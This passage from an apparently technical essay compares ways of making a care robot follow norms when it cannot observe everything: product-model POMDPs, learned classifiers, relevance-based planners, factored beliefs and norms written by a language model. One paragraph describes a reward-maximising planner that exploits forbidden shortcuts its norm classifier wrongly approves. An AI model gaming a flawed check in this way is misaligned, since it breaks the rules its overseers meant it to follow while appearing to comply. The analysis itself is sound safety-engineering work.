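| 10 | 944,784 | 7.6 megabytes | 5,693 |
| 20 | 55.8 billion | 446 gigabytes | 9,863 |

Going from five norms to twenty multiplies the number of states in the product model by about 14 million. It only triples the number of examples needed to learn the norms, because that number grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Learning from examples therefore uses data in place of most of the computation that the product model would need.

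But the formula leaves out the computation needed to find a hypothesis that fits the examples, which Stenseke notes can itself be intractable. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20 norms to search. A much quicker method starts with all 1,000 candidates and deletes each one that would forbid an action that staff labelled acceptable. Since this method could end with any subset of the list, the formula gives 69,615 examples, regardless of how many norms are in force. With 20 norms, that is seven times as much data as the home would need if it did the search.

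If the labels are correct and the list includes every real norm, this method never deletes a real norm, so its only mistakes are refusals of harmless actions. If staff label even one violation acceptable, this guarantee no longer holds.

Partial observability weakens the classifier's guarantee further. The formula assumes that some hypothesis makes no mistakes, but at the closed door every hypothesis makes some. After one sensor reading, even the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time about whether the room is occupied. Its error rate is 4.6% after two readings and falls below 1% only after five. When no hypothesis is perfect, a standard bound for coming within one percentage point of the best one requires about two million examples for 20 norms, instead of 9,863. The product model depends on the same sensor, but the planner can use it to calculate how much another reading would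 help.

### What a 1% error rate means

If errors are independent, a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of making at least one mistake in 100 decisions. To keep that chance at 5%, the error rate must fall to about 0.05%. For 20 norms and a hypothesis that fits perfectly, this raises the number of examples from 9,863 to about 192,000.

Real errors are often correlated. A classifier with an inaccurate model of one resident's routine may be wrong every time the robot visits that person. The chance of at least one mistake is then lower than if errors were independent, but the mistakes all affect the same resident.

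A planner can also favour actions that the classifier wrongly approves, without anyone intending it. Suppose the classifier wrongly approves 1% of forbidden actions, and the robot can choose from 100 forbidden shortcuts that are all quicker than the permitted route. The chance that the classifier approves at least one is again 63%, and a robot that maximises reward will then take an approved shortcut. The classifier's error rate could therefore be much higher in use than in testing, where staff chose the examples.

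An exact solution to the product model covers every history in the model, including rare ones, but it is wrong if the designers wrote the wrong norm or left out an event. The classifier may capture a custom that nobody could have written down, but its error rate is an average over situations like those in its training data, so it is a poor guide to how the classifier will perform in a rare emergency. For a norm such as calling for help, where one failure could kill someone, I would want the explicit rule even if learning took less work.

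### Comparisons on the same task

A fair comparison would test hand-written and learned norms on the same partially observable task with the same sensors, and measure violations, completed tasks, computing time and human labour. In their review of papers published before January 2024, Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams rarely shared test environments. Experiments generally compared an ethical method with an agent that had no ethics, not with another ethical method. The review lists only two papers under POMDPs.

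NormGym comes closer, because Li and colleagues tested the same model with and without telling it the norm. But the norm was the only thing ever hidden from the agent, and both tests relied on a language model to follow it. The result measures how much worse the model does when it doesn't know a rule, not how a planner with explicit norms compares with a learned classifier when the facts are hidden.

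### Considering only the norms that apply

Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest using heuristics to choose the relevant norms, so that the model does not have to include them all. Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues built a planner around this idea in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning* (2018). The planner first computes a policy for the task alone, then separate policies for combinations of norms that can apply in the same state. While acting, the robot checks which norms are active and looks up the matching policy.

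The full model with every norm took exponentially longer to compute as norms were added, and it could not be computed for more than 20 norms on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. Computation time for the smaller models grew polynomially when the number of norms that could interact was limited. Adding a norm also means recomputing only the smaller models it affects. The smaller models lose their advantage if every norm can interact with every other.

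If no more than two of the care robot's 20 norms are ever active together, this idea could reduce the total from 55.8 billion states to 28,336, divided among 211 small models that cover every case. A norm has to count as active as long as the robot has an obligation under it. Otherwise, the robot could fail to call for help once it left the room.

Separate policies can also conflict. One may send the robot into the next room, where different norms apply and another policy sends it back. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues' robot detects such loops and switches to a policy that considers all the norms involved. In one of their driving examples, the car still heads for a highway it is not allowed to use, because its current policy does not include that highway's rule, and then has to turn back. The smaller models earned somewhat less reward than the full one, possibly because of such detours.

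The robot in this method sees the state, so it always knows which norms are active. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues leave partial observability to future work. Under partial observability, a robot at a closed door does not know whether the privacy norm applies. If it ignores every norm that is unlikely to apply, the risks add up. With 20 independent norms that each have a 0.5% chance of applying, the chance that at least one applies is 9.5%. To be cautious, the robot could include every norm that might apply, but with a noisy sensor that may be nearly all of them.

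### Storing the norms separately

A factored model describes the world with separate variables instead of listing every combination of their values. Twenty norms then need 20 variables with three values each. If the robot also stores a separate belief about each variable, it needs 60 probabilities for the norms instead of 3.5 billion.

Separate beliefs make this saving possible, but they lose the connections between norms. Suppose the robot backs out of a dark room that was occupied with probability 0.2. If someone was there, it must both apologise and report the intrusion. The chance that it has both duties is 0.2, but a robot that treats them as independent calculates 0.04. It also calculates a 0.36 chance of having at least one duty, when the correct figure is 0.2. Designers can avoid these errors by using one shared variable for whether someone was there, but only if they notice the connection.

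A compact description does not make the underlying problem easy. Stenseke's summary lists results for finite MDPs ranging from problems that need very little memory to EXPSPACE-complete ones, which can need exponential memory. The difficulty depends partly on how compact the model's description is. Factoring helps when norms have little to do with one another and a planner can exploit that.

### Letting a language model write the norms

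Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested combining their planner with software that learns temporal-logic formulas from spoken or written instructions. A language model could translate a care home's handbook into such formulas for a planner to enforce.

This division saves designers work and keeps the norms in a form that people can inspect. If the language model has a 99% chance of translating each of 20 norms correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 82%. Although a wrong formula can cause the same violation every day, a person can check 20 formulas before the robot starts work, but not every future decision of a classifier. A formula can look right and still omit an exception or a contrary-to-duty obligation, so the reviewer would need to test these as well as ordinary cases.

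The planner's problem is the same size whoever writes the norms. Twenty norms with separate records still produce 55.8 billion states. The language model could choose three relevant norms for each errand, which would reduce the product model to 432 states. However, the planner would not guard against breaking a norm that the language model overlooked.

A language model that writes the whole POMDP must also supply its probabilities, and someone still has to test the sensor because a plausible guess can be wrong. Suppose the model gives the sensor an error rate of 10% when the true rate is 20%. After one "empty" reading, the planner calculates a 2.7% risk that the room is occupied. This is below the 5% limit, so it lets the robot in, although the actual risk is 5.9%.
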